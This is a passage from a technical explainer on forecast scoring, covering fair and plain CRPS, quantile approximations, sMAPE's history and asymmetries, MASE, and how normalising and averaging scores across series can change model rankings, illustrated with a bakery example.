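For the four samples at store A, the fair score is 15 − 140/12 = 3.33 loaves, just over half the plain score of 6.25. It can be computed from the sorted samples as before, with the levels (i − 1)/(m − 1) in place of (i − ½)/m. For four samples, the new levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

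If the samples are independent draws, the fair score equals the exact CRPS on average for any sample size of two or more, but a single fair score can be far off. For example, with two samples, the fair score is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, however far apart they are.

The fair formula is the right choice when the evaluator wants to judge the larger distribution that the samples represent, especially when models supply few samples or different numbers of them. Weather forecasters call a set of samples an ensemble and each sample a member. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair score because its average converges to the same value for any ensemble size.

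The plain formula is the right choice when users will act on the samples themselves. The scoringrules documentation page *Ensemble forecasts* gives this reason for making it the default. The plain formula also suits a model whose m values are meant to represent quantiles. Ferro cites Bröcker's proof that the expected plain score is best when the m values are the true quantiles at levels (i − ½)/m.

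Neither formula is quite right when the samples depend on one another. Ferro shows that fair scores exist only for some forms of dependence. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a global weather model whose ensemble combines several separately trained networks. It uses the plain formula because the ensemble members are not independent draws from one distribution, and adds that the choice matters little at around 50 members. This agrees with the one-part-in-m rule, which gives an excess of 2% at 50 members.

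The excess matters more when the ensemble sizes are far apart. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 10-member ensemble with a 200-member one that does not meet the fair formula's assumption. To match the sizes, the study reduces the larger ensemble to 10 of its quantiles and scores both with the plain formula. This probably leaves the larger ensemble with most of its advantage, because well-chosen quantiles represent a distribution much better than random draws do. For a correct standard normal forecast, the expected plain score is 0.568 with ten exact quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on, 0.621 with ten random draws, and 0.567 with 200 random draws. Picking ten of the 200 members at random would have been a fairer comparison.

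### The nine-decile approximation

Many time-series models return quantiles instead of samples, usually the nine deciles at levels 0.1 to 0.9. Evaluators then approximate CRPS by twice the average pinball loss over the K levels available:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)\approx\frac2K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{\alpha_k}\big(F^{-1}(\alpha_k),y\big).$$

*IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial time series, uses this formula with the nine deciles. For a standard normal forecast and an outcome of 0, the pinball losses at levels 0.1 to 0.4 are 0.128, 0.168, 0.157 and 0.101. The losses at 0.6 to 0.9 are the same values in reverse order, and the loss at the median is 0. The nine losses sum to 1.110, and multiplying by 2/9 gives 0.247. The exact CRPS is 0.234.

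When the forecast is correct, the approximation is also too high on average, at 0.617 instead of 0.564. A good forecast has its largest expected pinball loss at the median and its smallest near levels 0 and 1. The nine deciles omit the outer levels, so their average overstates the average over all levels. A finer grid reduces the error, and the 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99 give an expected score of 0.570. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) found the approximation very good with more than 20 quantile levels, when the quantiles were estimated from about 500 samples.

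The formula weights all levels equally, which makes sense only if they are evenly spaced. Otherwise, closely spaced levels count too heavily. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) uses the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, and weights each by the range of levels it represents.

Weights cannot recover how a forecast distributes probability beyond its outermost quantiles. Suppose two forecasts for store A have the same deciles, 60, 70 and so on up to 140 loaves. Both spread probability evenly between neighboring deciles and spread the lowest tenth evenly from 50 to 60. The short-tailed forecast spreads its top tenth between 140 and 150 loaves, and the long-tailed one between 140 and 340.

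| Loaves sold | Exact CRPS, short tail | Exact CRPS, long tail | Nine-decile score, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.33 | 8.97 | 8.89 |
| 300 | 183.33 | 165.77 | 186.67 |

CRPS gives little weight to the tails, and approximating it with nine deciles removes that weight entirely. On a day when a coach party buys everything in the shop, the long-tailed forecast scores almost 18 loaves better under the exact CRPS, but both forecasts get the same nine-decile score.

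The choice between CRPS and nine-decile loss can change the result of a comparison. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) compares its own method with a neural forecaster, DeepNPTS, on six datasets. The new method wins on five by CRPS but on only three by nine-decile loss. The paper attributes this to the neural forecaster's poor tails, since DeepNPTS's 95% intervals typically contained only 82% of outcomes. This explanation favors the score on which the paper's own method does better, but the low coverage supports it.

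*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is more reassuring about the central grid. It extended the levels to 0.01 and 0.99 and found that two models, Chronos-T5 and Sundial, were badly calibrated in the tails, with outcomes falling below their 0.01 quantile more than 10% of the time. But these models already looked poorly calibrated on the central grid, and the better-calibrated models did well in the tails too. The nine deciles are most misleading when a model is well calibrated in the middle of the distribution but not in the tails.

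Some models give only a median. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) scores time-series models on nine deciles but asks language models only for the median, because requests for many quantiles caused formatting errors. It acknowledges that this puts the language models at a disadvantage. If outcomes are standard normal, a perfect median has an expected absolute error of 0.798, while a perfect set of deciles has an expected score of 0.617. Part of that gap comes from the prompt, since the language models may have been able to give other quantiles too.

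### Why scores from different papers do not belong in one table

Here is the expected "CRPS" of the same correct standard normal forecast under several methods in current use:

| Method | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.564 |
| 10 samples, plain formula | 0.621 |
| 10 samples, fair formula | 0.564 |
| 100 samples, plain formula | 0.570 |
| 9 deciles, average pinball loss doubled | 0.617 |
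| 99 percentiles, average pinball loss doubled | 0.570 |
| 99 percentiles, average pinball loss not doubled | 0.285 |

The last row is a common source of error. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) points out that several studies of electricity prices report the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles as CRPS, which halves the score.

The other differences look small, but so are the gaps between models. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) presents TimesX, a benchmark of 190 real series with accompanying text. GPT-4o came first at 0.258. The language models Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.276 and 0.277, and the time-series model Sundial scored 0.278. Adding a score of 0.278 to this comparison that someone else computed from nine deciles could easily change the order, because the decile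 method alone can add about 9%.

TimesX uses ten samples per forecast and the fair formula, which it takes from an earlier benchmark, *Context is Key* (2024). Its scores are noisy because there are only ten samples, but the fair formula avoids the 10% excess of the plain one. Each sample is one run of the model, so a model that gave the same answer in all ten runs would be scored on its absolute error.

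Other 2026 papers use other grids. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, averages over 21 quantile levels, while *IND-Eval* uses nine. Many benchmarks also divide the score by the scale of the data or by a baseline's score, which is another reason reported scores differ.

Converting every model's output to the same quantiles removes some of these problems, but the conversion itself affects the score. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a benchmark that scores models on new data as it arrives. Without interpolation, for example, the 0.9 quantile of ten samples is the ninth smallest, so the nine deciles ignore the largest sample. The main text of *LiveHouse-TS* treats a point forecast as a distribution concentrated on one value, while its appendix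 describes creating a spread from repeated runs or resampled errors. These two approaches would give the same model different scores.

### What to state alongside a score

A reader can compare two CRPS values only if the evaluators state:

- how many samples they used per forecast, whether the samples were independent draws, and whether the formula was plain or fair;
- which quantile levels they used, how they weighted them, and whether they doubled the average pinball loss;
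- how they converted samples to quantiles, and how they scored models that gave only a single number;
- the units of the score, or what they divided it by.

For the bakery, one line is enough: "CRPS in loaves, fair formula, 100 independent samples per store and day."

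## Scoring a point forecast with sMAPE

The bakery's manager may want only one number per store, such as 100 loaves at A, 50 at B and 30 at C. If the stores then sell 110, 55 and 35, the forecasts miss by 10, 5 and 5 loaves. Store A has the largest error in loaves, but C has the largest error relative to its size. Percentage measures divide each error by the size of the quantity so that errors at large and small stores can be compared.

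The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides by the outcome. With y for the outcome and f for the forecast, each term is |y − f|/|y|. The three stores score 9.1%, 9.1% and 14.3%, and the MAPE is 10.8%. The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the outcome and the forecast instead:

$$\mathrm{sMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|y_i-f_i|}{|y_i|+|f_i|}.$$

Store A scores 2 × 10/210 = 9.5%, B also scores 9.5%, and C scores 2 × 5/65 = 15.4%, so the sMAPE is their average, 11.5%. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 200%, which it reaches when only one of the forecast and the actual value is zero, or when they have opposite signs.

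For positive numbers, sMAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. Forecasts of twice the outcome and half the outcome both score 66.7%. sMAPE is called symmetric because swapping the forecast and the outcome doesn't change the score.

### From Armstrong to the M3 competition

Businesses have long liked percentage errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) collects four surveys of the error measures organisations used. The absolute percentage error, which MAPE averages, had a share of 9% in 1982 and between 44% and 52% in the three surveys from 1995 to 2007.

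Scott Armstrong objected to MAPE in 1985 because it favours low forecasts. If sales cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low is never more than 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" that divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome. Spyros Makridakis proposed almost the same formula in 1993 as "symmetric MAPE", using an example in which either the forecast or the outcome is 100 and the other is 150. MAPE is 50% if the outcome is 100 and 33% if it is 150, while sMAPE is 40% in both cases.

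The statistician Rob Hyndman traced this history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog Hyndsight, and found mistakes at almost every step. Armstrong's formula has no absolute values in the denominator, so it goes wrong when a forecast or an outcome is negative. Makridakis took the absolute value of the sum. The M3 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 3,003 series and which Makridakis and Hibon reported in 2000, went back to Armstrong's version. Only an unpublished 2004 paper by Chen and Yang took the absolute value of each number separately, as in the formula above.

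Suppose the chain forecasts a loss of 40 euros for one day but makes a profit of 30. Armstrong's formula gives 2 × 70/(30 − 40) = −1400%, a negative error. Makridakis's gives +1400%, and Chen and Yang's gives 200%. All the M3 data were positive, but some of the forecasts were negative, so the choice of formula affected the results. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the three formulas.

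### One forecast, five values

Even when every number is positive, published sMAPE values can differ by a factor of 200. Here is the bakery's forecast under five formulas that share the name:

| Formula | Score for the three stores |
|---|---|
| Mean of 2\|y − f\|/(\|y\| + \|f\|), in per cent | 11.5% |
| The same without the factor 100% | 0.115 |
| Mean of \|y − f\|/(\|y\| + \|f\|), in per cent | 5.7% |
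| The same without the factor 100% | 0.057 |
| Sum of all 2\|y − f\| divided by sum of all \|y\| + \|f\|, in per cent | 10.5% |

The first four differ only by a constant, so they rank forecasters identically. The last can change a ranking because it weights each store in proportion to its sales. Store C has the largest percentage error but sells the least, so this weighting lowers the score.

The permetrics software library offers the first four as separate functions. Its documentation page, *SMAPE*, credits the version that runs from 0 to 100% to Makridakis, whereas Hyndman traces it to Flores in 1986.

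Other evaluators change the formula near zero. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses max(|y| + |f| + ε, 0.5 + ε) as the denominator, where ε is a small constant, because some of its demand data lie close to zero. As printed, this denominator also replaces the average of |y| and |f| with their sum, which would halve scores for values that are not near zero. Comparing two sMAPE values therefore requires knowing the formula used for each.

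### Equal misses, unequal scores

If store A sells 100 loaves, a forecast of 110 scores 20/210 = 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 20/190 = 10.5%. The miss is 10 loaves both times. The forecast appears in the denominator, so a higher forecast makes the denominator larger and the score smaller. The gap widens with the size of the miss:

| Forecast when the store sells 100 | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
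| 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 200 | 100% | 66.7% |

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, showed this and added that sMAPE does not always rise with the absolute error. In the example above, a forecast of 190 misses by 90 loaves and scores 62.1%, while a forecast of 50 misses by only 50 loaves but gets a worse score of 66.7%.

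People often get sMAPE's asymmetry wrong. For errors of the same size, sMAPE penalizes under-forecasting more than over-forecasting, but the permetrics page says the reverse. A survey, *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), claims that overestimates and underestimates of the same size contribute equally, and recommends sMAPE for inventory management for that reason. Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Anne Koehler stated the asymmetry of MAPE the wrong way round.

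"Symmetric" has two meanings here, which causes part of the confusion. *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) interprets Armstrong as wanting the worst possible low forecast, 0, to count as much as the worst possible high forecast, which is infinitely large. sMAPE does this because it is 200% for a forecast of 0 and approaches 200% as the forecast grows. Goodwin and Lawton want errors of equal size to count equally. For a given outcome, MAPE does this and sMAPE does not.

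Hyndman finds the dispute unhelpful because whether symmetry matters "depends entirely on the problem". For example, if a missed sale costs the bakery chain four times as much as an unsold loaf, a symmetric measure is wrong for it, and the pinball loss at level 0.8 is right. sMAPE is asymmetric too, but its asymmetry has nothing to do with costs. It penalizes under-forecasting about 1.1 times as heavily as over-forecasting for misses of 10%, and about 1.7 times as heavily for misses of 50%.

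It is also uncertain how much the asymmetry affects human forecasters. Patrick Bower argued in the practitioner journal Foresight (2025) that other factors influence their behaviour far more. But when software tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest score, the choice depends only on the score, so any bias in the formula directly affects which model is chosen.

### Outcomes of zero

If a store sells nothing, its sMAPE term is 2|f|/|f|, which is 200% for every forecast except 0. When store C is closed, forecasts of 1 loaf and 1,000 loaves therefore get the same score. If the forecast and outcome are both 0, the formula gives 0/0, so the value has to be defined separately. The permetrics library sets it to 0.

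MAPE is worse than sMAPE when the outcome is zero, because dividing by zero makes it infinite or undefined. Some programs leave days with zero outcomes out of the average. The textbook chapter *Error measures* objects that this ignores the forecast whenever demand is zero, and considers sMAPE's constant 200% not much better.

Zeros also change which forecast is best. Suppose the chain sells a special rye loaf. On 40% of days nobody buys one, on 30% of days one customer does, and on 30% of days a restaurant takes ten. The mean is 3.3 loaves and the median is 1. With 0/0 counted as 0, the expected scores are:

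| Forecast | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120% |
| 1 | 129% |
| 3.3 | 142% |
| 10 | 129% |

If daily rye bread sales are zero on more than half of all days, a forecast of 0 always gets the best sMAPE. It scores 200% on fewer than half of the days, while any other forecast scores 200% on more than half. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) makes this a central criticism, since forecasters often choose sMAPE precisely because their series contain zeros.

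Absolute error has a related weakness, because its best forecast is the median, which is also 0 when more than half the outcomes are 0. In the rye example the median is 1, so sMAPE leads to the useless forecast of 0 but absolute error does not.

### Which number to draw from a distribution

A forecaster who has a whole distribution and must hand in one number needs to know the measure first. Gneiting demonstrated this with a simulated asset whose daily value varies widely. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and always forecasts the true mean for the day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always 0.05. These are the average errors over 100,000 days:

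| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist wins on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist wins when the error is divided by the forecast. The statistician's only mistake was to submit the mean for measures on which a different number scores better. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge, who chose the best number for each measure, matches the statistician on squared error and beats all three on the rest.

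The mean minimizes expected squared error, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. The forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is the median of a different distribution, formed by multiplying the probability of each outcome y by 1/y and rescaling the total to 1. This gives small outcomes more weight, which lowers the forecast.

A die makes the effect easy to check. *Error measures* takes from Kolassa and Martin (2011) the task of forecasting its rolls, and works out the expected MAPE of several forecasts. The table adds the other three measures:

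| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 52% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 61% | 48% |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 | 71% | 47% |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 | 81% | 46% |
| 5 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 110% | 52% |

Squared error is lowest at the mean of 3.5, and absolute error is the same anywhere between 3 and 4. MAPE is lowest at 2, which is below the mean, and sMAPE is lowest at 4, which is above it.

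The best forecast for sMAPE comes from asking what happens when f rises slightly. For an outcome y below f, the score 2(f − y)/(f + y) goes up at the rate 4y/(y + f)². For an outcome above f, it goes down at the same rate. At the best f, the expected gains and losses balance. If p(y) is the density of a positive outcome, this means

$$\int_0^f \frac{y}{(y+f)^2}\,p(y)\,dy=\int_f^\infty \frac{y}{(y+f)^2}\,p(y)\,dy.$$

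The best forecast is therefore the median of the distribution after each outcome y is weighted by y/(y + f)². The weight is 0 at y = 0, rises to its maximum at y = f and falls for larger outcomes. Unlike the weight for MAPE, it depends on the forecast, so one has to solve an equation to find f.

For an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, p(y) = 1 on that interval. The integral of y/(y + f)² is ln(y + f) + f/(y + f), so the left side equals ln 2 − ½, or 0.193, for any f. The right side is ln((1 + f)/(2f)) + f/(1 + f) − ½. Setting the two equal gives

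$$\ln\frac{1+f}{f}+\frac{f}{1+f}=2\ln 2,$$

and the solution is f ≈ 0.556. The mean and the median are both 0.5, so 0.5 is the best forecast under squared and absolute error. Under MAPE the best forecast is 0, because outcomes close to 0 make the expected percentage error of any positive forecast infinite.

Forecasting 0.5 raises the expected sMAPE only slightly in this case, from 57.0% to 57.5%. The best forecast under sMAPE can also be below the median or equal to it. If the logarithm of the outcome follows a normal distribution, a common model for sales, the best forecast under sMAPE is the median, which lies below the mean. For a narrow distribution such as the five values for store A, the weights are nearly equal, and the best forecast is 100 under all four measures, including MAPE.

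Kolassa notes that the best sMAPE forecast for counts, such as loaves, is always a whole number, so a mean of 3.3 loaves can never be the best forecast. This is because the expected score is concave in the logarithm of the forecast f between two neighbouring possible outcomes, which puts its lowest point at one of those outcomes.

Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either announce the scoring measure in advance, or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the 0.8 quantile, and use a measure that fits it.

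### Stated uncertainty does not count

One forecaster may consider 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 loaves equally likely, another may consider 10, 100 and 190 equally likely, and a third may be certain of 100. If all three give 100 as their point forecast and the store sells 110, they each have an sMAPE of 9.5%, although their CRPS values differ.

One can score a distribution with sMAPE by finding the number with the lowest expected sMAPE under that distribution and scoring that number. Gneiting's general result implies that this rule is proper. It is not strictly proper, because all distributions with the same best number get the same score.

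### MASE, and how M4 combined the two

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, advised against all the measures used in the first M competition and in M3, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. MASE divides the average error of the forecasts by the average error that a simple baseline would have made on past data:

$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-f_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

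Here n is the number of past observations, h is the number of forecasts and m is the length of the season. The baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. For daily bread sales, m could be 7, so each Saturday's forecast is last Saturday's sales. If store A's sales typically differ by 15 loaves from one week to the next, a miss of 10 loaves gives a MASE of 0.67.

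MASE has no units, weighs high and low errors equally, and remains defined when some outcomes are zero. Hyndman and Koehler tried it on three real series, including share returns and sales of a lubricant, on which every other measure they considered gave infinite or undefined values for some forecasting method. MASE is infinite or undefined only if all the past values are equal.

It has weaknesses of its own:

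- A value above 1 does not mean that the forecasts are bad. The numerator often covers forecasts many steps ahead, while the denominator covers only one step or one season. *Error measures* cites a 2011 study in which competitive methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.
- The denominator can be tiny. If a product sold 20 loaves a day for 100 days and then 21, the average daily change is 0.01 loaves, and a miss of one loaf gives a MASE of 100.
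- A single large error can dominate the result, and the denominator is a reliable yardstick only if the series keeps changing by similar amounts over time. Chen and colleagues list both problems.
- It is a multiple of the absolute error, so its best forecast is the median, which is 0 for products that rarely sell.
- Evaluators often compute the denominator from the test period instead of the past, which gives a usable measure but a different one.

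The 2018 M4 competition, with 100,000 series, combined sMAPE and MASE into one number, the overall weighted average (OWA). The organisers divided each method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a simple benchmark and averaged the two ratios. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) report that the two measures had a correlation of about 0.90 in M4 but could still rank methods differently, which is why the organisers combined them.

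Ranking the top ten by sMAPE alone would have changed the order below first place. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) gives each method's improvement over a second benchmark, the average of three simple smoothing methods. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, was the clear winner on both measures, with improvements of 9.4% in sMAPE and 8.6% in OWA. The method in fourth place improved sMAPE by 6.8%, compared with 6.6% for the method in second. The method in ninth place would have been seventh on sMAPE alone.

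Entrants in the M4 competition submitted one set of point forecasts, which was scored on two measures with different optimal forecasts. Kolassa (2020) raised this issue in a commentary on the competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*. According to MOFC's *M4 competition* page, the organisers scored prediction intervals separately, using the MSIS. Agathangelou and colleagues count only 18 submissions with intervals among more than 50 valid ones.

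### Whether to keep using sMAPE

Kolassa calls sMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous" and says that forecasters should not use it. It is unnecessary on series that stay well above zero, where it is close to MAPE and adds little. On series with many zeros, MAPE fails and a replacement would be useful, but sMAPE is dangerous there. It gives 200% for any nonzero forecast when the actual value is zero, and it can favour a forecast of 0.

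Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, prefers modifying sMAPE to abandoning it. The modified measure, msMAPE, applies to forecasts and outcomes that are never negative, and Smyl designed it to cope with both sparse series and those with large values. It shares its abbreviation with an older modification by Chen and Yang, which adds a term to the denominator. This term stops zeros from inflating the score, but Chen and colleagues point out that it leaves the asymmetry in place. In a reply to Smyl, Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, called for simulations to show how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations. The rye-bread example suggests that such simulations should include a product that often does not sell, and should check whether a baker could use the best-scoring forecast.

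There are also reasons to keep sMAPE. It has no units, and people without statistical training understand percentages. Because it has an upper limit, one absurd forecast cannot ruin an average over thousands, as it can with MAPE. The formula has a principled justification too. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, derive |y − f|/(y + f), half the sMAPE term, as the smallest relative error at which the forecast and outcome could both be approximations of the same value. For 100 and 110 loaves, that value is 105, and both lie within 4.8% of it.

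The choice of measure may also matter less in practice than the criticism implies. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared common measures in a large empirical study and found that, on average, they ranked methods with only small discrepancies. This is reassuring for large collections of ordinary series, but an average can hide larger discrepancies on sparse ones.

People most often report sMAPE to compare results with past competitions, but this is the weakest reason to report it. Hyndman points out that all the forecasts submitted to M3 are available in an R package, so anyone can score them again with a better measure.

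## Averaging scores over series and datasets

CRPS is in the units of the data, so averaging a score in loaves with one in megawatts would be meaningless. Evaluators therefore divide scores by a measure of scale before averaging them. The results depend on the measure, on whether evaluators divide before or after summing over the series, and on the type of final average.

### Dividing before or after adding

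One method adds up the CRPS of every forecast and divides by the total size of the outcomes:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,t}\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{i,t},y_{i,t})}{\sum_{i,t}|y_{i,t}|},$$

where i runs over the series and t over the time steps. When the evaluator approximates CRPS from a grid of quantiles, this is the mean weighted quantile loss (WQL). For the bakery, it is the error in loaves per loaf sold.

Another method divides each series' score by that series' past variation, then averages over series. *fev-bench* does this with the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which has the same denominator as MASE. The printed formula sums the pinball losses at nine levels instead of averaging them, but the extra factor of nine cancels when the benchmark compares each model with a baseline. If the losses are averaged, the SQL of a single-number forecast equals its MASE.

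A third option is to divide by the score of a simple baseline, such as seasonal naive, on the same outcomes. Papers call both this ratio and the error per unit of outcome "normalised CRPS", so readers have to check which one a table contains.

Suppose the chain starts supplying a supermarket that sells about 1,000 loaves a day and a kiosk that sells about 10. On the test days, Model 1 has a mean CRPS of 50 loaves at the supermarket and 5 at the kiosk, Model 2 has 60 and 1, and seasonal naive has 120 and 5. In the past, sales one week apart differed by an average of 100 loaves at the supermarket and 4 at the kiosk.

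| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score ÷ total sales | 0.054 | 0.060 | Model 1 |
| Total score ÷ baseline's total score | 0.440 | 0.488 | Model 1 |
| Each score ÷ that shop's sales, then averaged | 0.275 | 0.080 | Model 2 |
| Each score ÷ that shop's past variation, then averaged | 0.875 | 0.425 | Model 2 |
| Each score ÷ baseline's score at that shop, then averaged | 0.708 | 0.350 | Model 2 |

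Model 1 scores better when the evaluator adds the shops together before dividing, and Model 2 scores better when the evaluator divides shop by shop, whatever the divisor. Model 1 is 10 loaves better at the supermarket and 4 loaves worse at the kiosk. If a misjudged loaf costs the bakery the same everywhere, it should choose Model 1. It could simply compare the totals of 55 and 61 loaves, because dividing by total sales gives every model the same denominator and cannot change the ranking on one dataset. If the question is how well a model will forecast a new shop of unknown size, the shop-by-shop average is more informative, and Model 2 is the better choice.

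Dividing by the size of the outcomes also assumes that zero means none of the quantity. An error of 2 degrees is 20% of a temperature of 10 °C but 0.7% of the same temperature in kelvin, 283 K. Electricity prices can be close to zero or negative, which makes their total size an almost arbitrary divisor. Dividing by past variation avoids this problem, because adding a constant to a series doesn't affect its changes. However, as with MASE, the denominator is close to zero if the series hardly ever changed. The *fev-bench* tasks were checked for this, and none has a denominator close to zero.

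### Arithmetic and geometric means of relative scores

Benchmarks cover many datasets, so they average scores again over tasks. Most first divide a model's score on each task by a baseline's score on that task. A relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline. The skill score is one minus the relative score, here 20%. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes the general form as the gain over another forecasting system divided by the gain a perfect forecast would bring.

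Even an ideal probabilistic forecast falls short of a perfect skill score. In the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, the ideal forecaster's skill score against the climatological forecaster is only 29%, and nobody with the same information could do better. A skill score of 30% on one dataset and 60% on another may therefore mean only that the second dataset is easier to predict.

The average of the relative scores can depend on the baseline. For example, on two tasks, model P might score 1 and 4 while model Q scores 2 and 2.2.

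| Baseline's scores | Relative scores of P | Relative scores of Q | Arithmetic means (P, Q) | Geometric means (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 2.2 | 2.5, 2.1 | 2.00, 2.10 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.55 | 1.0, 1.275 | 1.00, 1.05 |

Under the arithmetic mean, Q has the better average when scores are divided by the first baseline's, but P does when they are divided by the second's, even though the forecasts are the same. This happens because the arithmetic mean of relative scores is a weighted sum of the original scores, where each task's weight is one divided by the baseline's score on that task. The second baseline does badly on the second task, where Q is better than P, so that task gets less weight.

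The geometric mean multiplies the R relative scores and takes the R-th root. The baseline then separates out completely:

$$\Big(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\Big)^{1/R}=\frac{\big(\prod_r E_{rj}\big)^{1/R}}{\big(\prod_r E_{r\beta}\big)^{1/R}},$$

where E with subscripts r and j is the score of model j on task r, and β is the baseline. Every model has the same denominator on the right, so changing the baseline multiplies all the averages by the same number. Q's geometric mean is 4.9% higher than P's in both rows of the table. The same cancellation applies to any divisor that is fixed for a task. At the supermarket and the kiosk, Model 2's geometric mean is 0.49 times Model 1's, whether the evaluator divides by sales, by past variation, by the baseline or by nothing.

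The drawback of this stability is that the geometric mean counts only proportions. Suppose a model doubles seasonal naive's error at the supermarket, from 120 loaves to 240, and halves it at the kiosk, from 5 to 2.5. The relative scores are 2 and 0.5 and their geometric mean is 1, so the model looks as good as the baseline even though its total error is 117.5 loaves a day higher.

One very good result can also outweigh many bad ones. A model with a relative score of 0.01 on one task and 1.6 on nine others has a geometric mean of 0.96, and so a positive skill score, even though it is 60% worse than the baseline on nine of the ten tasks. A single score of 0 would make the average 0. For this reason, *fev-bench* clips relative scores to the range from 0.01 to 100. The ranking is independent of the baseline only if no relative score falls outside that range.

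The choice of baseline still affects how impressive a relative CRPS looks. Almost any reasonable distribution will beat a baseline that forecasts a single number. For example, if the outcomes are normal and the baseline forecasts their true mean, a normal forecast with the same mean and the correct standard deviation has a relative CRPS of 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though it predicts the centre no better.

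Something similar may explain a result in *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), which trained small forecasting models on artificial series. The best Chronos model trained on a single kind of artificial data beat seasonal naive as a probabilistic forecaster, with a relative CRPS of 0.936, but lost to it as a point forecaster, with a relative MASE of 1.290.

### When dividing breaks propriety

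A series' past variation is fixed before the forecast is made, so dividing the score by it is the same as multiplying by a constant, and the true distribution still has the best expected score. The size of the outcome and the baseline's score on that outcome are not fixed in advance, so dividing by either one can encourage hedging.

Consider a market stall that sells 50 loaves on a wet day and 150 on a dry one, with equal probability. A forecaster states probability p for 50 and 1 − p for 150. The CRPS is 100(1 − p)² on a wet day and 100p² on a dry one. If the evaluator divides each day's score by that day's sales, the expected score is

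½ × 100(1 − p)²/50 + ½ × 100p²/150 = (1 − p)² + p²/3.

Overstating the chance of rain improves the expected score from 0.333, for the honest forecast of p = 0.5, to 0.25, the best possible, at p = 0.75. This happens because the score divides each error by that day's sales. Sales are a third as large on wet days, so errors on those days count three times as much.

Pooling weakens the incentive, because one day's outcome hardly moves a total over many days. If the evaluator adds up the scores over several independent days and divides by total sales, the forecaster's best stated probability is:

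| Days pooled | Best stated probability of a wet day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.526 |
| 84 | 0.503 |

The gain from hedging is negligible with 84 forecasts, as in the bread chain's four test weeks, if the outcomes are independent. If the same weather decided all 84 outcomes, the best probability to report would still be 0.75.

Dividing by a baseline's score raises the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery write the general skill score as

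$$\frac{S_{\text{fcst}}-S_{\text{ref}}}{S_{\text{opt}}-S_{\text{ref}}},$$

where the three terms are the average scores of the forecaster, a reference forecast and a perfect forecast. In meteorology the reference is usually climatological. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, it might be a smoothed version of the local record for that date. For CRPS the perfect score is 0, and the formula reduces to one minus the relative score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this form are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

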